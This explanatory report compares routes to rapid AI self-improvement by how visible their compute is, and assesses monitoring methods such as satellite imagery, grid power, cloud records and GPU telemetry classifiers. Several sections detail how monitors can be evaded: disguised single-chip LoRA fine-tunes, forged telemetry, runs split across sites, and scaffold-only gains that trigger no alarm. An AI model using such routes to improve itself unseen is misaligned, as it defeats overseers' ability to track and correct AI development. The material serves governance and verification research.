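# Which routes to AI self-improvement need conspicuous computing power and which do not

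## How AI systems are improved and what makes computing conspicuous

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Training a leading model uses many of these chips for months. The chips draw electricity, produce readings about their own operation and appear in cloud records. Workload monitoring is the attempt to infer from these traces what the chips are doing. It could let a government, for example, follow AI development without relying on what developers report.

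If an AI system became much more capable within weeks, someone watching data centres might not notice. A large new training run would be easy to see. But developers also improve systems by rewriting the instructions a model receives, giving it better tools, or training it briefly on a few well-chosen examples, which can take a handful of machines an afternoon. How much watching data centres could reveal therefore depends on which kinds of improvement can produce a large gain and how visible each one is from outside.

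### The parts of a system that can change

Chatbots and coding assistants are built on language models. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. An algorithm then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

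Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, repeats this over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training covers all later training of the same model. One form is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as worked solutions to maths problems. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The report describes post-training as "moderately compute-intensive" and gives no chip count. That vagueness is reasonable, because post-training ranges from half an hour on 16 chips to an operation that fills much of a data centre.

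Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes as an adapter attached to a frozen base model. The added set is small because it consists of thin blocks. For example, a block of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds 67 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two blocks, one of 8,192 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,192, which together hold about 262,000 numbers, 0.4% as many.

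Inference means running a trained model to get output, and it does not change the model's weights. Every reply to a user comes from inference, as does the long intermediate reasoning that many recent models write before they answer.

A model's scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a text predictor do a job. *SIA* (2026), which describes an AI system that revises both its scaffold and its weights, lists the parts of a simple scaffold: a fixed text that precedes every request and frames the task, code that passes the model's requests for tools to the right program, and code that extracts the final answer from the reply. A better scaffold can make a model much more useful without changing its weights.

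These distinctions matter more than they did a few years ago. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

### When an AI does the improving

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, define self-improvement with the same two ingredients. They write an agent, meaning a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, as a pair

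A = (θ, Σ)

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. The agent improves itself when its own activity produces the signal for a change (a record of failures, say, or a proposed edit to its instructions) and the resulting change to θ or Σ persists. A chatbot that does better late in a long conversation because it has more to go on does not qualify, since the benefit goes when the conversation ends. In their account, changes to weights are slower and cost more computing, but the benefit carries across many tasks. Changes to the scaffold are faster and easier to undo.

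For judging rapid gains, it is more useful to define self-improvement loosely, as an AI doing work that human researchers would otherwise do, whether on itself, its successor or some other model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) provides a clear example. In 72 runs, AI systems wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks required keeping track of who believes what, including under deception. All 72 scaffolds raised the score, by 0.275 on average, and the best raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. The AI systems typically tested their work only five times while building a scaffold, on 5% of the problems. The study falls short of showing a system improving itself, since strong models were helping a weak one on a narrow family of tasks. But AI systems did all the improvement work, and it required no training.

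A given training run needs the same number of operations whether a human or an AI designs it. If an AI does the research, its own inference adds to the total computing required.

### What counts as a footprint

A workload's footprint is its size as measurable from outside. It includes the number of chips, the power they draw, how long they run, and how concentrated they are in one place.

For the largest training runs, the first three are all extreme. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, reports that the biggest runs now draw more than 100 megawatts (MW) and that many last over 100 days. Better chips and methods keep arriving during a run, which limits how long a run makes economic sense. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months.

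Training has favoured big single sites because the chips must constantly exchange results, but Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses, as Epoch AI notes. Inference is much easier to spread across sites because each user's request is independent of the others.

How conspicuous a training run is also depends on how much other computing surrounds it, and that amount has grown. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4's own run took 90 to 100 days. A run that once needed a whole cluster could now share a single facility with many other jobs.

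Whether an activity differs in kind from ordinary use is therefore a fifth property to consider alongside the four sizes. A pretraining run keeps thousands of chips working in step on one job for weeks, unlike ordinary use, where chips answer millions of unrelated requests. But an AI agent that tests new prompts overnight is doing inference, just as it would for a customer, so its work could be large and still hard to pick out. How often monitors can tell training from inference depends on which readings they can get.

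### From operations to megawatts

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a language model, a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills gaps in its database, uses this rule and counts only the active weights when a model uses just some of its weights on each token. Training a model with 500 billion active weights on 33 trillion tokens of text would take about 10^26 FLOP.

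Suppose each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts (kW) of electricity. Then:

- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 chips × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 MW

Over the 90 days the run consumes about 97 million kilowatt-hours (kWh).

The calculation uses the speed of an H100, the NVIDIA chip behind many recent models. NVIDIA lists it at 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure is for sparsity, a mode that skips zeros. Without sparsity the speed is half that, about 990 trillion. Real runs fall well short of this because chips sit idle until data arrives from memory or other chips, so the calculation uses 40% of it. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The result is about 43,000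 chips and 61 MW at 30%, and about 26,000 chips and 36 MW at 50%.

The power figure starts from the H100's rated maximum of 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives 1.4 kW per chip. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry used a larger overall multiplier of 2.5, which would raise the example to 56 MW. Both methods assume the chip runs at its rated maximum, so the actual draw could be somewhat lower.

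The 90-day duration is an assumption, and a long one for a gain "within weeks". Finishing the same run in three weeks would take about 138,000 H100s and 193 MW, while someone with only 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years. It is therefore hard to make a large run both fast and inconspicuous.

Newer chips shrink the footprint of a given run. According to NVIDIA, its GB300 system has 72 GPUs and reaches 360 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit formats, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU. SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300*, a vendor's specification page, confirms that this figure also assumes sparsity, so the usable peak is half. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists each chip's power as 1,400 watts. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA describes a 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs and 160 × 10^18 operations per second in the same formats, or 2.5 kW and 4 × 10^15 operations per second per GPU. The comparison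 below assumes the Rubin speed is without sparsity, keeps the 40% assumption throughout, and applies the H100's overheads to the GB300.

| Chip | Useful FLOP per second | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| GB300 | 1 × 10^15 | 2.8 kW | 13,000 | 35 MW |
| Rubin | 1.6 × 10^15 | 2.5 kW | 8,000 | 20 MW |

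So on the newest hardware the example needs a quarter of the chips and under half the power. Training in number formats with fewer bits could cut both further. Developers have so far used such savings for bigger runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 160,000 H100s and 225 MW over 90 days. Runs of 10^26 FLOP are no longer exceptional. The first model to pass that mark came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

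A draw of 45 MW would stand out at a site that normally draws 10 MW, but it is only about 2% of the 1.9 GW that OpenAI had available at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The calculation also covers only the final run. AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final run, as Ostrovsky (2026) points out in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

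*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tune at the other end of the scale. To make an existing model with 32 billion weights better at hard maths and science problems, they trained it on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is about 10 kWh, a third of the electricity an average American household uses in a day. Ostrovsky estimates that a short exchange with a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, so the fine-tune used about as much energy as 16,000 such exchanges, and ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users.

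The large run uses ten million times as much energy as the small one. That ratio is more reliable than the numbers used to calculate it, because the power per chip cancels out and a different guess about how efficiently the large run uses its chips would change the ratio by well under a factor of two. More importantly, the 7 chip-hours exclude the pretraining of the model that Muennighoff and colleagues started from, and the inference a Google model needed to write out reasoning for the 59,000 questions from which the team picked its 1,000. Improvements that need little computing usually depend in this way on someone's much larger run.

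### Putting cheap and expensive gains on one scale

Methods that use little computing power would not matter much if they brought only small gains. Gains are hard to compare, though, because ten extra points on a maths test may not represent the same progress as ten on a general-knowledge test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

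Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 40% on a maths test without a calculator and 50% with one. If a larger model of the same family needs 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training to score 50% without a calculator, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5 × 10^25 ÷ 10^25 = 5.

For anyone watching data centres, the unit measures the extra training compute they would have seen if the same improvement had come from a larger training run. If a new scaffold brings a gain of 5 to a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, the system performs as though its developer had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but without drawing the 225 MW that such a run would need. The equivalence holds only for the test in question. More pretraining tends to improve nearly everything a model does, whereas a tool such as a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark usually means less than five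 times the training compute would. The figure also depends on the family of models used for comparison, since some turn extra compute into better scores more efficiently than others.

### The routes in order of footprint

The table below ranks the main routes from most to least conspicuous. The figures in its second row are the roughest. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind the improvements they surveyed typically took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and about 10% at most. For the 10^26 example, 1% is 29,000 chip-days, or about 1,000 H100s for a month, and 10% is about 10,000 H100s for a month. Those proportions date from 2023, before developers began to scale up reinforcement learning, so some runs today are probably larger. Heavy inference has no fixed size, and at its upper end it could use about as many chips and as much power as the routes above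 it, while looking far more like ordinary use.

| Route | Chips | Time | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New large pretraining run | Tens to hundreds of thousands | Weeks to months | Yes, all of them |
| Large post-training run, including RL | Roughly 1,000 to 10,000, possibly more | About a month | Yes |
| Heavy inference, such as AI agents doing research or writing training data | A few to many thousands, easily spread out | Hours to months | No, unless someone then trains on the output |
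| Small fine-tune | 16 in the *s1* example | 26 minutes in the *s1* example; hours for larger sets | Yes |
| LoRA | One to a few | Minutes to hours | Only the added ones |
| New scaffold, tools or prompts | Those already running the model | Minutes to days | No |

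## What workload monitoring can detect

Monitors can observe computing at three levels: the whole site, the cloud provider's records, and the chips themselves. Monitors closer to the chip can detect smaller jobs, but they need more cooperation from whoever controls the chip.

### Satellite images and grid power

Anyone can buy satellite images of a data centre without asking its owner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) says these images show the main halls, substations, generators and cooling equipment, but nothing inside the building. Analysts can estimate a site's power capacity by counting its cooling units. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Epoch AI's version of this method gave 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The method can't measure how much power the site is using, because an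 image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning. Images also don't show whether a data centre is training a model or answering chatbot users.

Images are better at showing construction. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so satellites can give more than a year's notice of new capacity. Images can also show that an announcement was premature. In April 2025 the company building a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. A gain within weeks, however, would use chips already in place, so nothing outside would need to change. Satellites that measure heat might eventually help. One with a resolution of 3.5 metres launched in March 2026, but the Federation's study proposes this use without testing it.

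Small sites are hard even to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what data centres of three sizes would look like from outside, assuming nobody tries to hide them.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling equipment | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | One of several hundred data centres of this size or larger, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory |
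| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A mid-size business; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test they cite, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the change in cooling equipment. The 45 MW run from the previous section is well above 10 MW, while the 16 chips used for the *s1* fine-tune need about 22 kW. Even large sites can escape public notice. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but its catalogue of big data centres covers only 15% of the 20.2 million.

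Electricity records belong to utilities, so a government needs their cooperation, or a law, to use them. Data centres draw a high, steady load, unlike most businesses, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. The records show how much power a site uses, not what it uses the power for.

More frequent power readings could reveal more than hourly ones. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Hourly readings average out these changes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a site's main supply that takes at least two readings a second. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised large runs, with false alarms in 1% of the periods that contained no such run. Against the most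 effective of eight disguises they tested, it detected at least 87% of runs from a full day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

These figures come from a simulated data centre, and nobody has yet checked them at a real one. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so the 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm. The method is meant only for large runs. In the simulation, one run took 90% of the peak power available for AI work, while a few small training runs and fine-tunes shared the rest and counted as background.

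### Cloud and billing records

A developer who rents chips has to tell the provider how many, of what type and for how long, so the provider knows the size of a job before it starts. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what else cloud companies typically record. For maintenance, they track energy use, traffic between machines, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some also track processor and memory use. For billing and security, they keep customers' names, addresses, card details and IP addresses. They do not collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because doing so would breach confidentiality.

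Seferis and Fist propose that providers use these records to check whether a job exceeds set limits on its number of operations, its speed and its rate of traffic between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training and should be examined further. They suggest setting the limit on operations at 10^24, which is about 1,000 H100s running for a month on the assumptions used earlier.

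This rule mostly measures the size of a job. A busy chatbot service could easily exceed the limits on operations and speed without changing any weights. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies rent on this scale and inspectors could check each case. They did not try the rule on real jobs, so nobody knows how many false alarms there would be. The rule would also miss small training jobs such as the *s1* fine-tune, which used about 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the suggested limit. A provider would have a record of the rental but no reason to look at it.

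Regulators can see these records only if providers share them, which so far they do only in part. A developer that runs its own data centre has no outside provider to keep such records.

### Readings from each chip

NVIDIA's chips constantly measure their own activity, and software can collect these readings without slowing the work or revealing the model, its data or its code. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether nine readings, taken once a second, are enough to recognise training. They cover processor activity, memory activity, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing into and out of the chip.

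They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the data-centre chips that AI companies use. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and built a classifier from 400 decision trees, which vote on whether each window shows training. On runs held back for testing, the results were:

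- **Accuracy**, the share of all windows labelled correctly: 98.2%
- **Recall**, the share of training windows caught: 98.9%
- **False-positive rate**, the share of other windows wrongly labelled as training: 3.06%

Detection is fast, since five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy. The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. Rahman and Tajdari left out each of nine GPU models in turn, then tested the classifier on undisguised work running on the omitted model. It was right every time for eight of the models and more than 99% of the time for the ninth.

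Disguised training is harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari grouped their disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family without training it on any examples from that family. It caught 92.2% on average. It did best on training that used several chips, catching at least 99.6%, partly because the chips must keep exchanging results, which creates a distinctive traffic pattern. The only family it caught less than half the time was a disguised LoRA fine-tune on a single chip, at 42.6%. The designers of that disguise knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After Rahman and Tajdari added examples of the disguise to the training data, the classifier caught every case, so the 42.6% figure applies when the classifier has not seen this disguise before.

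A small fine-tune is harder to recognise than a large run because it can fit on one chip, while a large run needs many. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips in a single machine, so applying their results to runs with thousands of chips is an extrapolation. It is probably a safe one, since larger runs exchange even more data between chips. They did not test chips from other makers, such as Google's, or a live service with many simultaneous users, so the false-positive rate in a working data centre could be quite different.

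#### Why training looks different

Training a model on a text takes about three times as many operations as running the model on it. The extra operations are the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Someone disguising a training run would still have to do the backward pass to train the model in the usual way.

Extra computing alone doesn't prove that a chip is training a model, because inference on three times as much text could require the same amount. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training set-ups had a ratio of computing to memory traffic within the range for training. Their classifier therefore also relies on how the readings change over time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that power dips briefly when the chip writes the new weights to memory after the backward pass, and that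 this dip most clearly set training apart.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, supports the idea that training has a recognisable rhythm. Its method learned only from power readings taken while a chip trained Llama language models. Training runs for Qwen, another family of language models, looked similar, while inference and the training of an image model looked clearly different. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary. The experiment used one chip and no disguised workloads, so it is weaker evidence than Rahman and Tajdari's, but it suggests that a monitor may not need examples of every model in advance.

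#### Whether the readings are genuine

All of Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody can forge the readings. That is fairly realistic for rented chips, because the cloud provider collects the readings and the customer cannot alter them. But a company that owns its chips controls the software that reports the readings, so it could send false ones. They conclude that monitoring such a company would require protected circuits or firmware to take the readings, a digital signature on each report, and proof that the monitoring program is the approved one. They leave building these to future work.

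A chip's owner can't rewrite the measurements of a sensor outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models it hadn't been trained on. It caught 48–88% of disguised LoRA fine-tunes when it hadn't been trained on that disguise, and at least 98% with an added rule that detects the dip in current during the weight update. But an inspector has to install the probe and protect it from tampering, which would be hard to do for every chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores another fallback for when neither the chip's own counters nor the computer around it can be trusted. The method times computations and memory access, because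 these timings change when the chip is busy with other work.

### False alarms

An error rate of 3% sounds low, but most jobs in a data centre may not be training. Suppose a monitor checks 100 training jobs and 10,000 others, and judges each from a single 30-second window. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates:

- 100 × 98.9% ≈ 99 true alarms
- 10,000 × 3.06% = 306 false alarms

Only 99 of the 405 alarms, or 24%, would be correct in flagging training. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97% of the same classifier's alarms were correct. Only the mix of jobs differs, as training made up more than half of the windows in that test.

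Taking more readings could greatly reduce errors, depending on why they happen. If each error happened by chance, a monitor could flag a job only when at least three of five windows looked like training. An ordinary job would then have about a 0.03% chance of being flagged, so the 10,000 ordinary jobs would produce about three false alarms, and the monitor would still catch nearly all the training. If the errors instead come from particular jobs that resemble training the whole time, taking more readings would not help.

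| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | 99 | 306 | 24% |
| Three of five windows, if errors are random | 100 | 3 | 97% |
| Three of five windows, if the same jobs always cause errors | 99 | 306 | 24% |

The evidence points towards the bottom row. Rahman and Tajdari found that accuracy barely improved when they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes, which suggests that many errors come from the nature of the job. They do not report error rates for whole jobs, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two extremes. The alarm rule also matters. If errors were random, a monitor that raised an alarm at the first suspicious window would wrongly flag about 98% of ordinary jobs within an hour.

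*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a three-out-of-five rule on real recordings. The method learns the current that a chip draws during the work its owner has declared, rather than what training looks like, and flags anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms on a busy chip. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour.

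Kimpson's recordings also show that a classifier can perform badly on kinds of work that were not in its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two versions of their classifier. On Kimpson's recordings, one version mistook prompt reading, a normal part of inference, for training in every window. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but completely missed a disguised training run that the first had caught. Both teams used the same type of chip. Kimpson's own method has a similar weakness, since the owner must declare every kind of work and the inspector must record each one under conditions that rule out hidden training.

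A monitor could also ignore small jobs. If only 50 of the 10,000 ordinary jobs used more than 1,000 chips, checking just those would give one or two false alarms. This is the most practical way to look for large training runs, but it misses small fine-tunes.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have made a similar choice. Several laws apply only to developers whose models took more than a certain amount of computing to train, known as a compute threshold. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, summarises the main ones:

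| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Office can exempt a model above its threshold or include one below it. The United States has no equivalent federal law. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the states took their approach from a 2023 federal order, which the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. The current administration opposes state regulation of AI, and in June 2026 it set up a voluntary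 scheme that gives the government early access to new models.

These laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of the duties that METR lists involves monitoring chips or power, so regulators largely depend on developers to report crossing a threshold. Outside monitoring could help check this, though more effectively for some laws than others. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,200 H100s for 90 days and draw about 4.5 MW, less than half the size at which satellite searches have worked.

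Improvements made after the main training run add very little to a count of operations. The *s1* fine-tune, for example, used about a millionth of the EU threshold. California's law covers some later improvements through reporting requirements. Large developers must publish a report when they release a substantially updated model, and must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from AI they use internally. Here too, the state relies on the developer's account.

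Some proposals for international agreements go further. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, four of which set computing thresholds, with bans starting between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. One of the four adds a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training and would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. The *s1* fine-tune ran on 16 H100s, enough to be monitored, but used only a ten-thousandth of the post-training FLOP limit. Another proposal would require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable, however little computing it takes. That rule targets improvement directly, but readings from chips could not show whether someone had broken it.

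### Runs divided among providers or sites

Seferis and Fist argue that cloud providers could usually recognise a training run that a developer had split into smaller jobs to stay under a threshold. If the jobs run one after another, adding up a customer's jobs gives the same total as a single run. This is why Seferis and Fist set the limit for an individual job at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. If the jobs run at the same time, they have to exchange results, and providers could notice the traffic and count the jobs together. In ordinary training, each job sends roughly as much data as the whole model after every step, which is about a terabyte for a model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each.

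Researchers have found ways to train with about 500 times less communication between chips. Seferis and Fist think providers could still spot the exchanges, because they remain large and happen at regular intervals. The experiments they cite also used small models, with up to a billion weights, on 32 chips. Their detection method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end. Nobody had shown that this works for the largest models, but it is the development most likely to undermine their argument.

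The organisational requirements may be harder to meet. Providers would have to verify who their customers are and share records with each other or with a regulator, including across borders. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a slower run would produce an outdated model. These checks would not cover a company that spreads a run over its own data centres. In that case, inspectors would need meters or chip readings at every site and a way to compare them.

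### Training and improvement

Even a perfect classifier would only identify whether a workload is training. Someone worried about a rapid gain wants to know whether a system is improving, and training and improvement often occur separately.

Much training produces no important improvement, as when a company's experiment fails or a customer fine-tunes a model to match a house style. In one of Kimpson's tests, the chip ran every step of training but discarded each update, so the model never changed. The monitor still flagged every window. An alarm gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, but they would have to test the model to learn whether it had improved. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should bring in outside evaluators for each new leading model and at least every six months for their most capable ones. A model that improved within weeks could easily do so between two evaluations.

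Improvement without training is the more serious gap because it triggers no alarm. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, AI systems nearly doubled a smaller model's score by writing better scaffolds for it. The chips ran only inference, so even a perfectly accurate classifier would have found no training.

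## Large training runs

Pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) are the routes most likely to stand out from ordinary computing, because both occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. An RL run looks different from a pretraining run from the outside because it spends much of its time doing inference.

### Why pretraining needs so many chips

Large training runs need many chips partly because of how much they must keep in memory. During training, the chips must hold every weight, the latest adjustment to it and running averages of past adjustments, which typically takes about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 500 billion weights therefore needs 8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing this data alone would take about 100 of them.

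Most of the tens of thousands of chips in a large training run are there to save time. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million H100-days, so 100 chips would need 79 years. Chips can share the work of a single update to the weights, but they have to combine their results before starting the next update, which builds on the last. The whole group therefore works in step until the run ends. According to gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, outside estimates of how long the largest runs last are usually three to four months (*gw's Shortform*, 2026).

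Leading models don't always need the largest runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

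| Training compute | H100s for 90 days | Power on H100s | Power on Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 | 225 MW | 100 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 20 MW |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW | 6 MW |

The bottom row illustrates "far less" and is not a figure from Anthropic. On the newest chips, such a run would draw less than the 10 MW at which satellite searches have worked. More likely, it would use a small part of a much bigger site. In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion, anticipated that single AI companies would have 1 GW campuses by 2026. A 14 MW job would use 1.4% of such a campus's power. A model that takes less than 10^26 FLOP in total also stays below the thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

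### How a reinforcement learning run differs

In a reinforcement learning run, only the weight updates involve the backward pass that distinguishes training from other work. Generating the model's attempts at a task is inference, and scoring them, for example by running tests on repaired software, may run largely on ordinary processors.

Inference could take up more than half of the run's chip time. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generating the attempts accounts for 2 ÷ 8 = 25% of the operations. It takes a larger share of the time because a model generates tokens one after another, and the chip reads the weights from memory again for each one. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating and 40% when training, the time per token is proportional to 2 ÷ 0.10 = 20 for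 generating and 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15 for training, so generating takes 20 ÷ 35 = 57% of the chip time.

Developers may also discard attempts that the model can't learn from, such as those at tasks it always solves. Discarding them further increases the share of computing power used for inference.

| Share of attempts used for training | Inference as a share of operations | Inference as a share of chip time |
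|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 57% |
| Half | 40% | 73% |
| A quarter | 57% | 84% |

The 10% and 40% speeds are assumptions, and real systems vary widely. But the general point holds whenever chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that RL compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. At the speeds above, and with no discarded attempts, an RL run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 5.1 million H100-days, compared with 2.9 million for a pretraining run with the same number of operations. Finishing the RL run in 90 days would take 56,000 chips and up to 79 MW. About 32,000 of those chips would generate attempts and 24,000 would update weights.

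Someone reading telemetry from every chip might therefore see a training job less than half the size of the real run, next to what looks like a busy inference service. Unlike pretraining chips, the chips that write the attempts do not have to exchange results with one another for every update, because the attempts are independent. But they need fresh copies of the weights from time to time, which a service for customers does not.

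More chips can't shorten an RL run indefinitely. If one attempt takes 100,000 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the attempt lasts 33 minutes. A thousand rounds, each waiting for the one before, would take 23 days however many chips the developer had. Developers can save time by overlapping the rounds, but training on long tasks still takes a long time.

### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5

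OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although it very likely took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning.

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they found RL methods that taught models to reason at length before answering. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training had started so small. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Its illustration, in round numbers, is:

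- **Older methods:** $200 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $202 million
- **Newer methods:** $20 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $22 million

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it depends on the benchmark. If it applied to a 10^26 FLOP run, 90 days of pretraining would need 4.5 MW instead of 45 MW.

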